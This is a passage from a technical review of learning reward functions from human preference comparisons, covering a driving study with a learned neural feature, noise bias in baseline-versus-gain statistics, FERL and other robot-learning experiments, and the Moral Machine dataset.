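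The results are more convincing together than individually. If the mixed model were as likely to do worse as to do better for each person, the chance of 14 or more improvements among 15 people would be about one in 2,000. This sign test ignores the size of the gains. It also treats the 15 people as independent, but they all answered the same test questions, so it is stronger evidence of an average gain on those 75 pairs than of one in driving generally.

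Katz and colleagues also tried a second learned feature and found it redundant. This could suggest that one feature had picked up everything the hand-designed ones missed, but the form of the model makes redundancy likely in any case. The two learned features affect the reward only through their weighted sum,

$$w_1\phi_1(x^t) + w_2\phi_2(x^t)$$

which is a single number for each state. A network with 100 hidden units can usually come close to that number with one output. Nothing in the training rewards the two outputs for measuring different things, either. Nor can a second output supply anything that the network's inputs lack.

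### What user 1's feature measured

Katz and colleagues plotted the learned feature against the state of the car to find out what the networks had learned. For user 1, the feature peaked sharply where the car points straight down the road and also reflected closeness to the other car. The engineers had already thought of both factors, and the network seems to have changed how the reward depends on them.

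The hand-designed heading feature is almost flat near its maximum, falling only to 0.99 when the car is 8 degrees off. A much steeper drop would better match the preferences of a person who dislikes even a slight angle. In an invented example, the car is 8 degrees off in all ten states of ride C, while on ride D it points straight ahead in nine states and is 26 degrees off in one. The hand-designed feature totals 9.90 on both rides, but a sharper feature, $\exp[-(\alpha/5)^2]$ with $\alpha$ the angle in degrees, totals 0.8 on ride C and 9.0 on ride D.

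As with the driver who judges a ride by its closest approach to another car, the sharper peak adds information only if a model has just the totals, which do not distinguish C from D. A model that keeps the heading value of every state already has that information, so the sharper peak is only a better formula for using it. An engineer who had seen the plot could write the sharper feature by hand in one line.

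Other users' networks may have learned things about a single state that the four features don't capture. The lane feature has the same value at the centre of all three lanes, and the heading feature has the same value whether the car points slightly left or slightly right. A network that is given the car's sideways position could learn that someone prefers the right-hand lane, which no weighting of the four features can express.

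### The best trajectory for each user

Katz and colleagues also looked at the trajectories that maximise the fitted rewards and report that the learned feature produced unique results for each user. They say Sadigh and colleagues found in 2017 that different users' reward functions were very similar.

This contrast has two possible explanations. People's tastes may differ in ways that a short list of weights can't represent, in which case the earlier models made people look more alike than they are. Or the networks may exaggerate the differences. With 601 parameters and 70 answers, networks trained for two people with identical tastes would still differ, because the networks start from different random values and people answer inconsistently. Unique trajectories are therefore weak evidence of unique tastes. The five networks that Katz and colleagues kept for each user could be used to test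 the two explanations. If the best trajectories differ much more between users than between one user's five networks, the differences probably reflect taste. A stricter test would train the networks on separate halves of a user's answers.

If the learned feature gave User 3 a distinct trajectory too, it changed the car's behaviour without improving the predictions. This could happen because the test covers only the order of the options in 75 pairs, while a planner searches all possible trajectories for the one with the highest reward. A network can leave the order of all 75 pairs unchanged and still assign a high reward to a trajectory unlike any in the test.

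### Why noise makes high scorers appear to gain less

The paper gives no statistic relating each person's baseline (the accuracy of the hand-designed model) to their gain from the learned feature. Such a statistic would be hard to interpret, because the gain is the mixed model's accuracy minus the baseline. If chance makes a person's baseline too high, their gain will look too small, and vice versa.

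To see how large the effect is, write the measured baseline as $b = B + e$ and the mixed model's measured accuracy as $m = M + f$, where $B$ and $M$ are the true accuracies and $e$ and $f$ are the errors from testing on only 75 answers. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

$$\mathrm{cov}(b,\, m-b) = \mathrm{cov}(B,\, M-B) - \left[\mathrm{var}(e) - \mathrm{cov}(e,f)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the true relationship. The bracket is positive unless the two models share almost all their errors, so the measured relationship is more negative than the true one.

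Medical researchers have known about this for more than fifty years and still run into it. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to have a stronger effect in patients with very high pressure. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that the change in a score is always correlated with the starting score, usually negatively.

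Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, demonstrate the problem by generating random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary subjects, with no treatment effect and no connection between the two scores. The correlation between baseline and improvement was −0.67, close to the theoretical value of −0.71. Sorting the subjects into high and low scorers did not help, because the low scorers appeared to improve and the high scorers to get worse, and both changes were statistically significant.

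The effect should be weaker in the driving study, because Katz and colleagues tested both models on the same answers. If a person picks the worse option by mistake, both models are likely to be marked wrong. The following estimate of the remaining effect uses assumed values, not results from the paper. It assumes that the learned feature helps everyone equally, that people's true baselines have a standard deviation of 6 points around 80 per cent, and that the two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs. With 75 test answers, the measured baseline has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the expected correlation between baseline and gain is about −0.34. In a sample of 15 people, the observed correlation could easily range from −0.7 to slightly above zero by chance.

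The person with the highest measured baseline is the most likely to have had a lucky test. Under the same assumptions, the top scorer among 15 would have a baseline about 5 points too high. Some of this luck would also raise the mixed model's score, so the measured gain would be about 3 points too low. If the learned feature added 3 points for everyone, we would therefore expect the top scorer to show no gain, which is what user 3 showed.

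High scorers also have less room to improve. A person with a noise ceiling of 90 per cent and a baseline of 88 can gain at most two points, while someone with the same ceiling and a baseline of 70 can gain 20. This limit is real, unlike the effect of noise, but it would make gains smaller for high scorers even if the learned feature closed the same share of the gap between baseline and ceiling for everyone. Estimates of each person's ceiling would be needed to tell whether that share also differs.

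### Ways to correct for the noise

Several methods can remove or reduce the bias, but accuracy scores cause problems for each. The oldest method, which Oldham proposed in the 1960s, correlates the gain with the average of the two scores instead of the baseline. The correlation is zero when the scores are pure noise. However, the method was inaccurate in simulations by Chiolero and colleagues when the true change varied from person to person. Lega and colleagues point out that it also assumes both scores have the same error variance. Accuracy scores violate this assumption because their standard error depends on the accuracy itself. With 75 answers, it falls from 4.6 points at 80 per cent accuracy to 3.5 points at 90 per cent.

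*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends looking at the ratio of the variances instead. If the learned feature mainly helps people with low baselines, the 15 accuracies should be closer together for the mixed model than for the hand-designed one. A ceiling also complicates this comparison, because accuracies bunch together anyway as they approach it.

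A method by Blomqvist adjusts the slope of gain on baseline directly:

$$\text{adjusted slope} = \frac{\text{measured slope} + k}{1-k}$$

where $k$ is the share of the variance in measured baselines that comes from error. Chiolero and colleagues found it accurate in their simulations when $k$ was known. Applied unchanged to the driving study, it would overcorrect, because it assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. In the example above, the measured slope is −0.23 and $k$ is 0.37, so the formula gives +0.22, although the true slope is zero. To fix this, one would replace the $k$ in the numerator with $k(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of the two models.

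A simpler option is to measure the baseline on half of the test pairs and the gain on the other half. The errors are then independent, which removes the artificial negative link. However, the baseline becomes noisier, which makes any real relationship look weaker. In the example, each half contains about 37 pairs, and the measured slope would be less than half the true one, which might be too small to detect with 15 people. A longer test would help more. With 300 pairs per person, the standard error of the baseline would fall to 2.3 points.

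### Where the average gain came from

The sign test shows that the mixed model was better on average. The learned feature is the obvious explanation. But Katz and colleagues also retrained the weights on the four hand-designed features when they trained the mixed model, so some of the improvement could come from better weights on those features.

This contribution may well be small. If the hand-designed model has the right formula, 100 answers already determine its four weights well. But if the formula is wrong, no single set of weights is best for all purposes. The best weights then depend on the pairs and on the fitting method, and retraining could matter more. Three further comparisons would show how the gain breaks down:

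| Model | What it can improve on compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| Four features, weights from the questioning | |
| Four features, weights retrained like those of the mixed model | The weights |
| Flexible function of the four feature values in each state, summed over the trajectory | The formula |
| Mixed model with the full state as input | Information that the four values leave out |

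The retrained hand-designed model is easy to fit. Its loss has a single lowest point whenever the answers determine the weights, so it does not need 40 attempts as the networks do. This control would not require new participants. The example commands in the companion code load a file of user 1's answers and pass the weights from the end of the questioning into the training, so anyone with the files for all 15 users could run it.

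Overfitting is a less likely explanation for the gain. Seventy answers contain at most 70 bits of information, far too little to determine 601 parameters. But a network that had only memorised chance patterns in the training answers would tend to do worse on the test pairs, and the mixed model did better. The shortage of data matters more for user 3. The four features may have been sufficient for this user, or they may have missed something that the network couldn't learn from 70 answers. A test after a single round of questioning can't distinguish between the two.

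The choice of questions could bias the gain in either direction. Pairs generated from the hand-designed features may rarely differ in whatever those features miss, which would give the network little to learn and little chance to improve predictions on the test. But software that looks for informative questions tends to pick pairs for which the current weights give no clear favourite. A small contribution from a fifth feature can decide which option in such a pair ranks higher, so the network may receive unusually useful training examples.

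### Choosing questions for a model that learns its features

A natural improvement would be to let the learned part of the model influence which question comes next. This is difficult because the usual methods need a probability distribution over the parameters, which is much harder to handle with 601 parameters than with four.

In 2020, Biyik and colleagues had already replaced the linear formula with a Gaussian process, a distribution over smooth functions, and chosen questions to learn about the function as a whole. Their method can learn, for instance, that someone likes speed only up to a point. But Katz and colleagues note that it still relies on hand-designed features as inputs. It can correct a wrong formula but can't supply information missing from those features, which would make it a good candidate for the flexible model in the table.

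*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) deals with the number of parameters directly. The method first trains a reward network on an initial set of comparisons and records the parameters $\theta$ at every training step. A singular value decomposition of this record finds the few directions in which the parameters moved most. From then on, the method only considers networks of the form

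$$\theta = \theta_* + A z$$

where $\theta_*$ is the final result of the initial training, the columns of $A$ are the chosen directions, and $z$ is a short list of numbers. It maintains a Gaussian distribution over $z$, uses it to select a question from a pool, and updates the distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities. The network has thousands of parameters in many applications, but the software has to keep track of only a few numbers.

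The initial comparisons are important because later answers can move the network only along the directions in $A$, which come from the first round of training. If the first questions never vary how abruptly the car brakes, the network may have no direction that corresponds to braking, and later questions could do little to correct this. It is worth including some random pairs in the first round, even though they are less efficient for estimating the weights of known features.

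*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets people answer that two states are equivalent, with the aim of learning more from each question. Training then pulls the two states' rewards together, and a separate setting controls how much these answers count. In the driving study, this option could have exposed errors that a forced choice hides. If the hand-designed model strongly favours one ride and the person has no preference, a forced choice will agree with the model about half the time, while an answer of "equivalent" will always contradict it.

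In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which option they prefer and which of its features they prefer. This led to accurate rewards with fewer comparisons in tests with images and text, and in an experiment where people foraged for mushrooms. The method works best for features that people can recognise and name. User 1 might have been able to report that the car's heading mattered, but probably not that the reward should fall steeply within the first few degrees.

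Sometimes all the features are present, but the person's earlier teaching has left some of their weights uncertain. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, handle this case by directing questions at the uncertain features and telling the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, their choice of questions beat a standard active-learning method by up to 30.8 per cent with few questions.

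## Robot experiments with missing or poorly taught features

The driving study could not show whether the four hand-designed features were sufficient for user 3, because nobody knows that user's true reward function. Experiments with simulated people avoid this problem. A simulated person is a program that answers questions according to a reward function the researchers chose. The researchers can therefore give a robot every feature in that function, which makes the features sufficient, or leave one out to see the effect.

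They can also score the robot's behaviour directly. The usual score is regret:

$$\text{Regret}(\tau) = R^{*}(\tau^{*}) - R^{*}(\tau)$$

Here $R^{*}$ is the true reward function, $\tau^{*}$ is the best trajectory under it, and $\tau$ is the trajectory the robot chooses after learning. A regret of zero means no other trajectory would suit the person better.

### Taking a feature away

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compared three ways for a robot arm to learn what a simulated person wants. Coactive learning adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features. FERL, from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), also adjusts weights but can first learn a feature that the list lacks. Mehta and Losey's method trains neural networks to output a reward from the full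 state and any features the robot has.

In all three tasks, the robot arm had to reach a goal. On the way, it had to stay close to the table, avoid passing over a laptop, or hold a cup upright, depending on the task. Each reward function had two features, the distance to the goal and one specific to the task. The robot got both features, only the distance to the goal, or neither. Ten simulated people taught each robot with one demonstration of the whole task and 19 corrections, in which the person pushes the arm onto a better path.

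A correction is a kind of comparison, since the person presumably prefers the corrected path to the original. The network method creates more comparisons by adding small, smooth distortions to each demonstration or correction, then trains the networks to give the person's version a higher reward than the distorted ones. A single demonstration therefore supplies many training pairs that the person never judged.

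The table shows how the regret of the network method compared with that of the other two after all 20 inputs.

| Features given | Table task | Laptop task | Cup task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | Worse than FERL; no significant difference from coactive learning | Worse than both |
| Distance to goal only | Better than FERL; no significant difference from coactive learning | Better than both | Better than both |
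| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

Mehta and Losey plot the regret as curves and report significance tests, so the table gives directions without sizes.

The top row is closest to user 3's case. The hand-designed features were sufficient, and the networks had the same features plus the full state. The extra information brought no benefit, and in the cup task the networks did worse. This fits the theory that when no features are missing, the additional parameters only add estimation error. The laptop task also indicates that the comparison was noisy, because the networks were significantly worse than only one of FERL and coactive learning, even though the two methods work in much the same way when the robot already has all the features.

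A separate test, with 15 simulated people and six inputs each, compared networks that had no features with a Bayesian method that had all of them. Their regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.548). This suggests that networks can sometimes perform nearly as well as a method with a complete feature list after little teaching, though it doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good.

The middle row is harder to interpret for FERL because the paper describes FERL's extra teaching inconsistently. In the description of the procedure, FERL receives ten additional demonstrations for each missing feature, outside the 20 inputs, but in the discussion of the results, it learns the feature from the first four interactions.

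### More comparisons, worse behaviour

Mehta and Losey also ran an experiment with pairwise comparisons. They simulated 500 people, each with random weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions. The feature-based learner was DemPref, a Bayesian method by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues that starts from the demonstration and then selects informative questions. The networks received no features.

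DemPref ended with lower regret than the networks when it had all three features. When one feature was removed, its regret rose as it received more answers, and after ten answers the networks had lower regret. More comparisons made the robot's behaviour worse in this experiment, whereas the theory of log loss suggests that they would eventually stop helping a model with a missing feature.

Mehta and Losey's explanation is that DemPref attributes every answer to the features it has. In an invented example, a person wants the arm to stay low and away from a ball on the table. Each unit lower is worth 0.5 to this person, and each unit of clearance from the ball is worth 1. In the pairs of trajectories on offer, going one unit lower brings the arm 0.8 units closer to the ball on average, so the person loses 0.3 for each unit of lowering and usually picks the higher path. A model without the ball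 feature learns that the person wants the arm to stay high. When the ball is somewhere else, the robot still carries its cup high above the table, even though the person wants it low.

This model predicts answers to similar questions fairly well, and its log loss on them would still tend to fall with more data. But it causes problems when the robot plans a path where height and clearance are no longer correlated. The spread of the Bayesian estimate doesn't reveal the problem, because all the candidate reward functions lack the same feature and the spread shrinks with every answer.

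Networks trained with answers to informative questions did better than those trained with answers to random questions, and both did better than networks trained only on the demonstration. To choose informative questions, Mehta and Losey trained three networks on the same data and looked for pairs on which each network's prediction was confident but the predictions disagreed. This method takes less computation than the alternative it replaces, a probability distribution over all the parameters.

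### Choosing among 30 features

A robot can also have all the right features along with many useless ones. In the aircraft study by Bewley and colleagues, three simulated judges compared flights by a fast jet, and all three used a subset of the 30 features that the reward models received. The models had to learn which features mattered and how, but they did not need to discover new ones.

In Follow, the jet had to turn onto another aircraft's path and stay there. In Chase, it had to pursue an aircraft that flew erratically, and in Land, it had to approach a runway. Bewley and colleagues fitted two kinds of reward model, a neural network and a reward tree, to 1,000 comparisons. A reward tree uses yes-or-no rules, such as whether the altitude is below 50, to sort each moment of a flight into a group, and gives each group a reward. About 20 groups were enough, so an engineer could read the trees.

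The scores below are medians over ten runs. Each score is the loss from using the learned reward instead of the true one, divided by the loss from flying at random. A score of 0 means the learned reward does as well as the true one, and 1 means it does no better than flying at random.

| Task | Features in the true reward | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3 | 0.000 | 0.120 |
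| Chase | 4 | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 13 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The negative score means the jet flew slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest the learned reward may be easier for the planning software to optimise.

Both models did well, but both had the engineers' features as inputs, so the study didn't test what happens when engineers overlook a feature. The results do show the value of a flexible formula. The judge in Chase wants the other aircraft to be exactly 20 units away. A weighted sum that uses distance as a feature can't express this, just as it couldn't express a driver's preference for 80 per cent of full speed. The judge in Follow uses a weighted sum, so a plain linear model could have matched it exactly. It would have been useful to see how many comparisons such a model needs, but the study did not include one.

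When the judges made no errors, using more than 1,000 comparisons brought little improvement, and using a quarter as many caused no major drop in performance. In a further test, the judges sometimes picked the worse flight, and performance held up until about 20 per cent of their answers were wrong.

### How FERL detects and learns a missing feature

FERL starts when a person corrects the robot. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its only feature is the height above the table. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop. Coactive learning would use a change in height to explain the push. FERL first checks whether the robot's existing features can explain it.

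The journal version by Bobu and colleagues gives the test in its clearest form. The robot works out how much the push changed its known features, then calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on them. Its confidence in its own features is

$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a_H\rVert^2 - \lVert a_H^{*}\rVert^2}$$

where $a_H$ is the person's push and $a_H^{*}$ is the smallest equivalent one. As an invented example, take a push of strength 5. If the person lifts the arm, nearly all of the effort goes into changing the height, so the smallest equivalent push might have strength 4.8 and the denominator is about 2. If the person pushes sideways, the height hardly changes, a push of strength 1 would have done the same, and the denominator is 24. The robot's confidence is then 12 times lower. Below a set threshold, it concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person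 to teach it.

A clumsy push also lowers the confidence, so the robot may ask for a new feature when the person just pushed badly. Comparisons have the same ambiguity. In the choice model behind FERL, $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so it plays the same role as the overall size of the weights in the Bradley-Terry model. Small weights after many answers can mean that the person chooses inconsistently, or consistently but for reasons outside the model. Asking some questions twice, as one would to estimate the noise ceiling, can separate these two cases.

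The person teaches the feature by giving feature traces, which are movements that start where the feature is strongest and end where it is weakest. For the laptop, the person places the arm directly above it and moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person does not have to assign a number to any position.

A neural network $\phi$ with two layers of 64 units then learns to reproduce the order of the states in each trace. Its loss has two parts:

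$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}} \;-\; \lambda\sum_{\text{equal}} \log\frac{e^{\phi(s)+\phi(s')}}{\left(e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}\right)^2}$$

The first sum covers every pair of states in which $s$ comes before $s'$ in the same trace. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the strength of a feature instead of a reward. The second sum covers pairs of starting points and pairs of end points from different traces. Each term is smallest when both states have the same feature value, which puts all the traces on a common scale. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums.

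This produces a lot of training data from a little teaching. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the 2021 paper, contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten such traces provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. These 7,500 pairs cover a wide range of states, but they are far from independent, because a single movement determines all 741 ordered pairs in a trace.

The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the original push. It updates the weights by

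$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the robot's planned trajectory, $\tau_H$ is the trajectory after the push, and $\alpha$ is the step size. (The paper writes its weights as costs, so the sign there is reversed.) The push lowered the total of the laptop feature, so its weight becomes negative, and the robot plans a new path around the laptop. In practice, the software changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

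### How well taught features work

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network to give demonstrated trajectories higher rewards than other trajectories. The true reward gave equal weight to one feature the robot already had and one it lacked. The missing feature was the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, or the distance to a person. A third feature, the cup's angle, had zero weight, to test whether the methods could learn to ignore it. Both methods had the known features.

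The researchers measured how far each learned reward was from the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's whole range, many of them far from anything the teacher had shown. FERL was more accurate than the competing network with every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations. Its errors shrank as the number of traces grew, while the network's errors showed no such trend. Paths planned with FERL's rewards also scored better under the true reward.

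The competing network had more data by one measure, with an average of 61 states per demonstration. But a demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once, while a trace isolates one feature. The result is therefore as much evidence for more specific teaching as for learning a separate feature. Training FERL's networks on positions and orientations together worked poorly because of accidental correlations between them, so the researchers had to decide which might matter for each feature and give the network only that one.

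The network learned simple features, such as the distance to the laptop, from only about four traces. It needed more for a feature that penalised passing between two objects, and even then it learned only the feature's general shape.

Twelve people new to FERL taught features by moving a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to those of experts than to untrained networks. Rewards built on them still beat deep inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, and the researchers told the participants which features to teach. The 2022 extension by Bobu and colleagues also covers robots that start without any features, where the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features.

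These results seem to conflict with those of Mehta and Losey, whose networks beat FERL when a feature was missing, but the two groups trained their networks differently. Bobu and colleagues used only demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey also used corrections and added distorted copies of every input. It may also matter that each group's method won in its own experiment.

### Asking for the reason behind a choice

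Feature traces require an interface that lets the person move the robot. Asking for a reason along with each choice takes less work. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu and co-authors asked people which feature was most responsible for their preference. A choice gives at most one bit of information. Naming one of seven features can add up to $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, but usually adds less because some features are much more likely answers than others.

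In the driving example at the start, the cautious ride was better on collisions and worse on speed. If the person picks it, the software can't tell from that choice alone whether collisions matter a lot to them or speed matters very little. An answer of "the distance to the other car" favours the first explanation.

These questions can speed up the estimation of weights, but the person can only name features that are on the list. If braking isn't listed, a passenger who chose a ride because the other one braked too hard would have to give a false reason. With a "something else" option, the questions would also test for missing features. The feature-level questions of Peng, Sun and colleagues can likewise only help with features that the software can ask about.

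The importance of a listed feature can depend on the circumstances. A robot should keep away from a stove when it is hot, but the distance hardly matters when the stove is cold. Adding temperature to a weighted sum of features does not solve this, because if both trajectories in a pair pass the same stove, the temperature is the same for both and cancels out of the difference in reward. The model needs a feature that combines distance with temperature. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns such combinations separately from the person's general priorities, such as safety over speed, which stay the same in every context. It uses comparisons designed to isolate the effect of context on a single feature.

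### A known feature with an uncertain weight

More comparisons of the right kind can resolve uncertainty about a feature's weight, but if the feature is missing from the model, there is no weight to estimate. An uncertain weight normally has a wide distribution in a Bayesian fit, but there is no such sign of a missing feature.

Merker and colleagues studied a case in which the distribution is misleading even though the feature is on the list. Their robot first learns from ten demonstrations by a simulated person who ignores one or two of the features that matter. For instance, the person may forget to keep a coffee cup away from a bystander. A standard Bayesian method treats this neglect as evidence about what the person wants, and must use its first questions to correct the error.

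Their method sorts the features into three groups before it asks anything, and uses a different starting distribution for each:

| Group | Starting belief about the weight |
|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | No information, so any weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Close to zero |

The software identifies the underspecified features from their variance in the demonstrations. It finds the irrelevant ones by asking a language model about each feature ten times and taking the majority answer. A standard rule for choosing informative questions then selects mainly questions about the underspecified features, because the uncertainty is in those features.

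Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated tabletop scenes, each with four relevant features and four distractors. They measured the true reward of the trajectories that the fitted model ranked highest. The largest advantage over standard active learning in any of 20 configurations was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in a scene with two underspecified features. The average advantage was 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, and these averages are a better guide to what a user could expect.

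In some runs, the robot also told the simulated person which feature it was unsure about, and the person then judged the trajectories by that feature alone. With one underspecified feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then fell, because the length of the weight vector is capped. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for the laptop and 0.6 for the bystander. If answers about the bystander push that weight up to 0.9, the laptop's weight can be at most 0.44. The robot quickly learns from these answers that the person wants it to avoid the bystander, but it doesn't learn how much distance from the laptop the person would give up for that.

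Twelve real participants then answered questions about the coffee scene. The improved starting distribution and the explanations each led to better rewards, by about the same amount, and combining them worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but the participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, a trade-off that the simulated answers had also not revealed.

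The pool of available trajectories also limits what a robot can learn from questions. In a kitchen scene, a robot arm carried a knife near a stove and a cat. After ten questions from the standard method, it still took the knife closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. Few trajectories in the pool stayed clear of both, so few comparisons could have taught the robot to balance the two.

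### The limits of simulated people

Simulated people choose by the rule that the learning software assumes. The judges in the aircraft study follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and their preferences depend only on the listed features. A real user may care about features that are not on the list, so the experiments with all features known show the best case for hand-designed features.

Real people also make systematic mistakes, which do not average out over many answers. Mehta and Losey give the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short. Bewley and colleagues tested one such bias by simulating judges who gave too little weight to the early part of each flight. They found both kinds of reward model fairly robust to it, but they could only simulate a bias they already knew about.

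The researchers also decide how much the missing feature matters. In the tests of FERL, it had the same weight as the only other feature that counted. In Mehta and Losey's experiment with 500 simulated people, it was one of three features with random weights. A feature that engineers overlook after thinking carefully about a task may matter much less. These experiments show what happens when the list of features lacks something important. A hand-designed model that already predicts well is a different case, so we can't assume gains of the same size in the driving study.

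The significance tests also provide little evidence about human users. With 500 simulated people, even a small difference can be significant, but significance only shows that the program would produce the same result again. Mehta and Losey also recruited 15 real participants, who taught the robot with six inputs each, and their method had lower regret than two of its three competitors on every task. But none of the four methods in that study used hand-designed features, so it can't show how real people would fare with a feature list.

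Even the real participants in the study by Merker and colleagues followed assigned preferences rather than their own. The researchers told them four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, showed them three good trajectories, and then measured how well the robot recovered the assigned reward. If participants had followed their own preferences, the researchers would have had no true reward function to compare the result with and would have had to test the model on held-out choices instead.

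## Large datasets of human choices

Detecting a small gain from learned features takes a lot of data. Suppose two models pick different options in 8 per cent of comparisons, and one of them is 1.2 percentage points more accurate. The difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,200 test answers, and the driving study had 1,125 from all 15 users combined. Psychologists, economists and transport researchers have far larger datasets, in which people follow their own preferences rather than assigned ones. The choices involve moral dilemmas, lotteries or train journeys instead of trajectories, but the usual model is also a weighted sum of hand-designed features, which a logistic formula turns into a probability.

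Researchers can fit a hand-designed model and a neural network to larger and larger samples of human choices and find the sample size at which the network starts to predict better. They can also start with poor hand-designed features, improve them step by step, and measure how much of the network's advantage remains after each step.

### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose what an automated car should do when it is bound to kill someone. The car will kill one group if it stays in its lane and another if it swerves. The groups include 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog. Some dilemmas have a crossing signal, so that one group is crossing legally and the other illegally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries.

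Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians. Their hand-designed model gives each group a value:

$$v = \sum_i u_i\, l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ in the group, and $u_i$ is the value of saving one of them. The variable $f_m$ is 1 if moral rule $m$ applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is the weight of that rule. The model starts with two rules. One penalises a group that the car must swerve to save, and the other penalises a group that is crossing illegally. The chance of saving a group is the logistic function of the difference in value, so this is a Bradley-Terry model with 22 weights.

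The neural network receives the same facts, encoded as 42 numbers: 20 character counts for each side, the position of the car and the state of the signal. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and more than 3,000 parameters. Agrawal and colleagues fitted every model to about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest.

| Hand-designed model | Accuracy | Network's advantage, in points | AUC |
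|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only (the two rules) | 63.0% | 13.8 | 0.631 |
| Utilities only (the 20 characters) | 71.9% | 4.9 | 0.779 |
| Both | 75.6% | 1.2 | 0.814 |
| Both, plus six contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% | 0.8 | 0.823 |
| Further contrasts added | 76.4% | 0.4 | 0.825 |
| Two-way combinations added | 76.4% | 0.4 | 0.829 |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8% | 0.0 | 0.830 |
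| *Neural network* | 76.8% | | 0.833 |

The network's advantage shrinks from 13.8 points to nothing as the hand-designed model improves. A plain model with 22 weights, built before anyone had looked at what the network learned, already comes within 1.2 points of the network. In the driving study, 1.2 points would have been less than one of the 75 test questions.

The size of the gap also depends on what kind of mistake the hand-designed model makes. The duties-only model has no information about who the pedestrians are, so it treats a child and a cat the same. The model with both parts has the same complete description of the dilemma as the network, so its features are sufficient in the theory's sense, and the remaining 1.2 points come entirely from the formula that combines them. These data therefore measure the effect of a wrong formula in one well-studied task, but they don't show what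 a network could add if the engineers had failed to measure something.

The zero in the table is partly a result of when Agrawal and colleagues stopped adding features, because they continued until the two models were as close as possible. A different network might also have done better than this one. The final model's published list has 211 weights, nearly ten times as many as the model with 22, for a gain of 1.2 points. Fifteen million decisions are enough data to fit the extra weights, but one person's answers to 100 questions about a car would not be.

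### Learning curves

Agrawal and colleagues also fitted the models to smaller samples, drawing five random samples of each size. The hand-designed models did very well on small samples and hardly improved with larger ones. The network did badly on small samples, but it improved as they grew and eventually overtook the hand-designed models. The theory predicts this pattern when a flexible model can reach a lower error given enough data but has more parameters to estimate.

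They plot the curves without stating the crossing point, but their fit statistics allow a rough estimate. They report the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a model's misfit with a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is negligible in a dataset of this size, so half of their normalised AIC is approximately the average log loss, about 0.526 for the model with 22 weights and 0.500 for the network. If each parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the loss after training on $n$ decisions, a network with about 3,500 parameters starts to predict better than the smaller model at around 66,000 decisions. Parameter count is a poor guide to a network's estimation error, so this figure is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but it is far more than any one driver would answer.

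The network in the driving study helped even though it had only 70 answers to train on. One likely reason is that Katz and colleagues added their network to the hand-designed features, so it only had to learn a correction. The Moral Machine network had to learn everything from its data, including that people prefer saving two pedestrians to saving one. The four driving features may also leave out more of what people care about than the 22 dilemma features do.

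In another test, Agrawal and colleagues gave the network the six contrasts as additional inputs. This improved its predictions with small samples, but with large ones the networks with and without the contrasts performed almost identically. The contrasts are calculated from the character counts, so they add no new information, and with enough data the original network could construct them itself. For a flexible model, a good hand-designed feature like these therefore helps only when data are limited.

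### How the network helped to design the features

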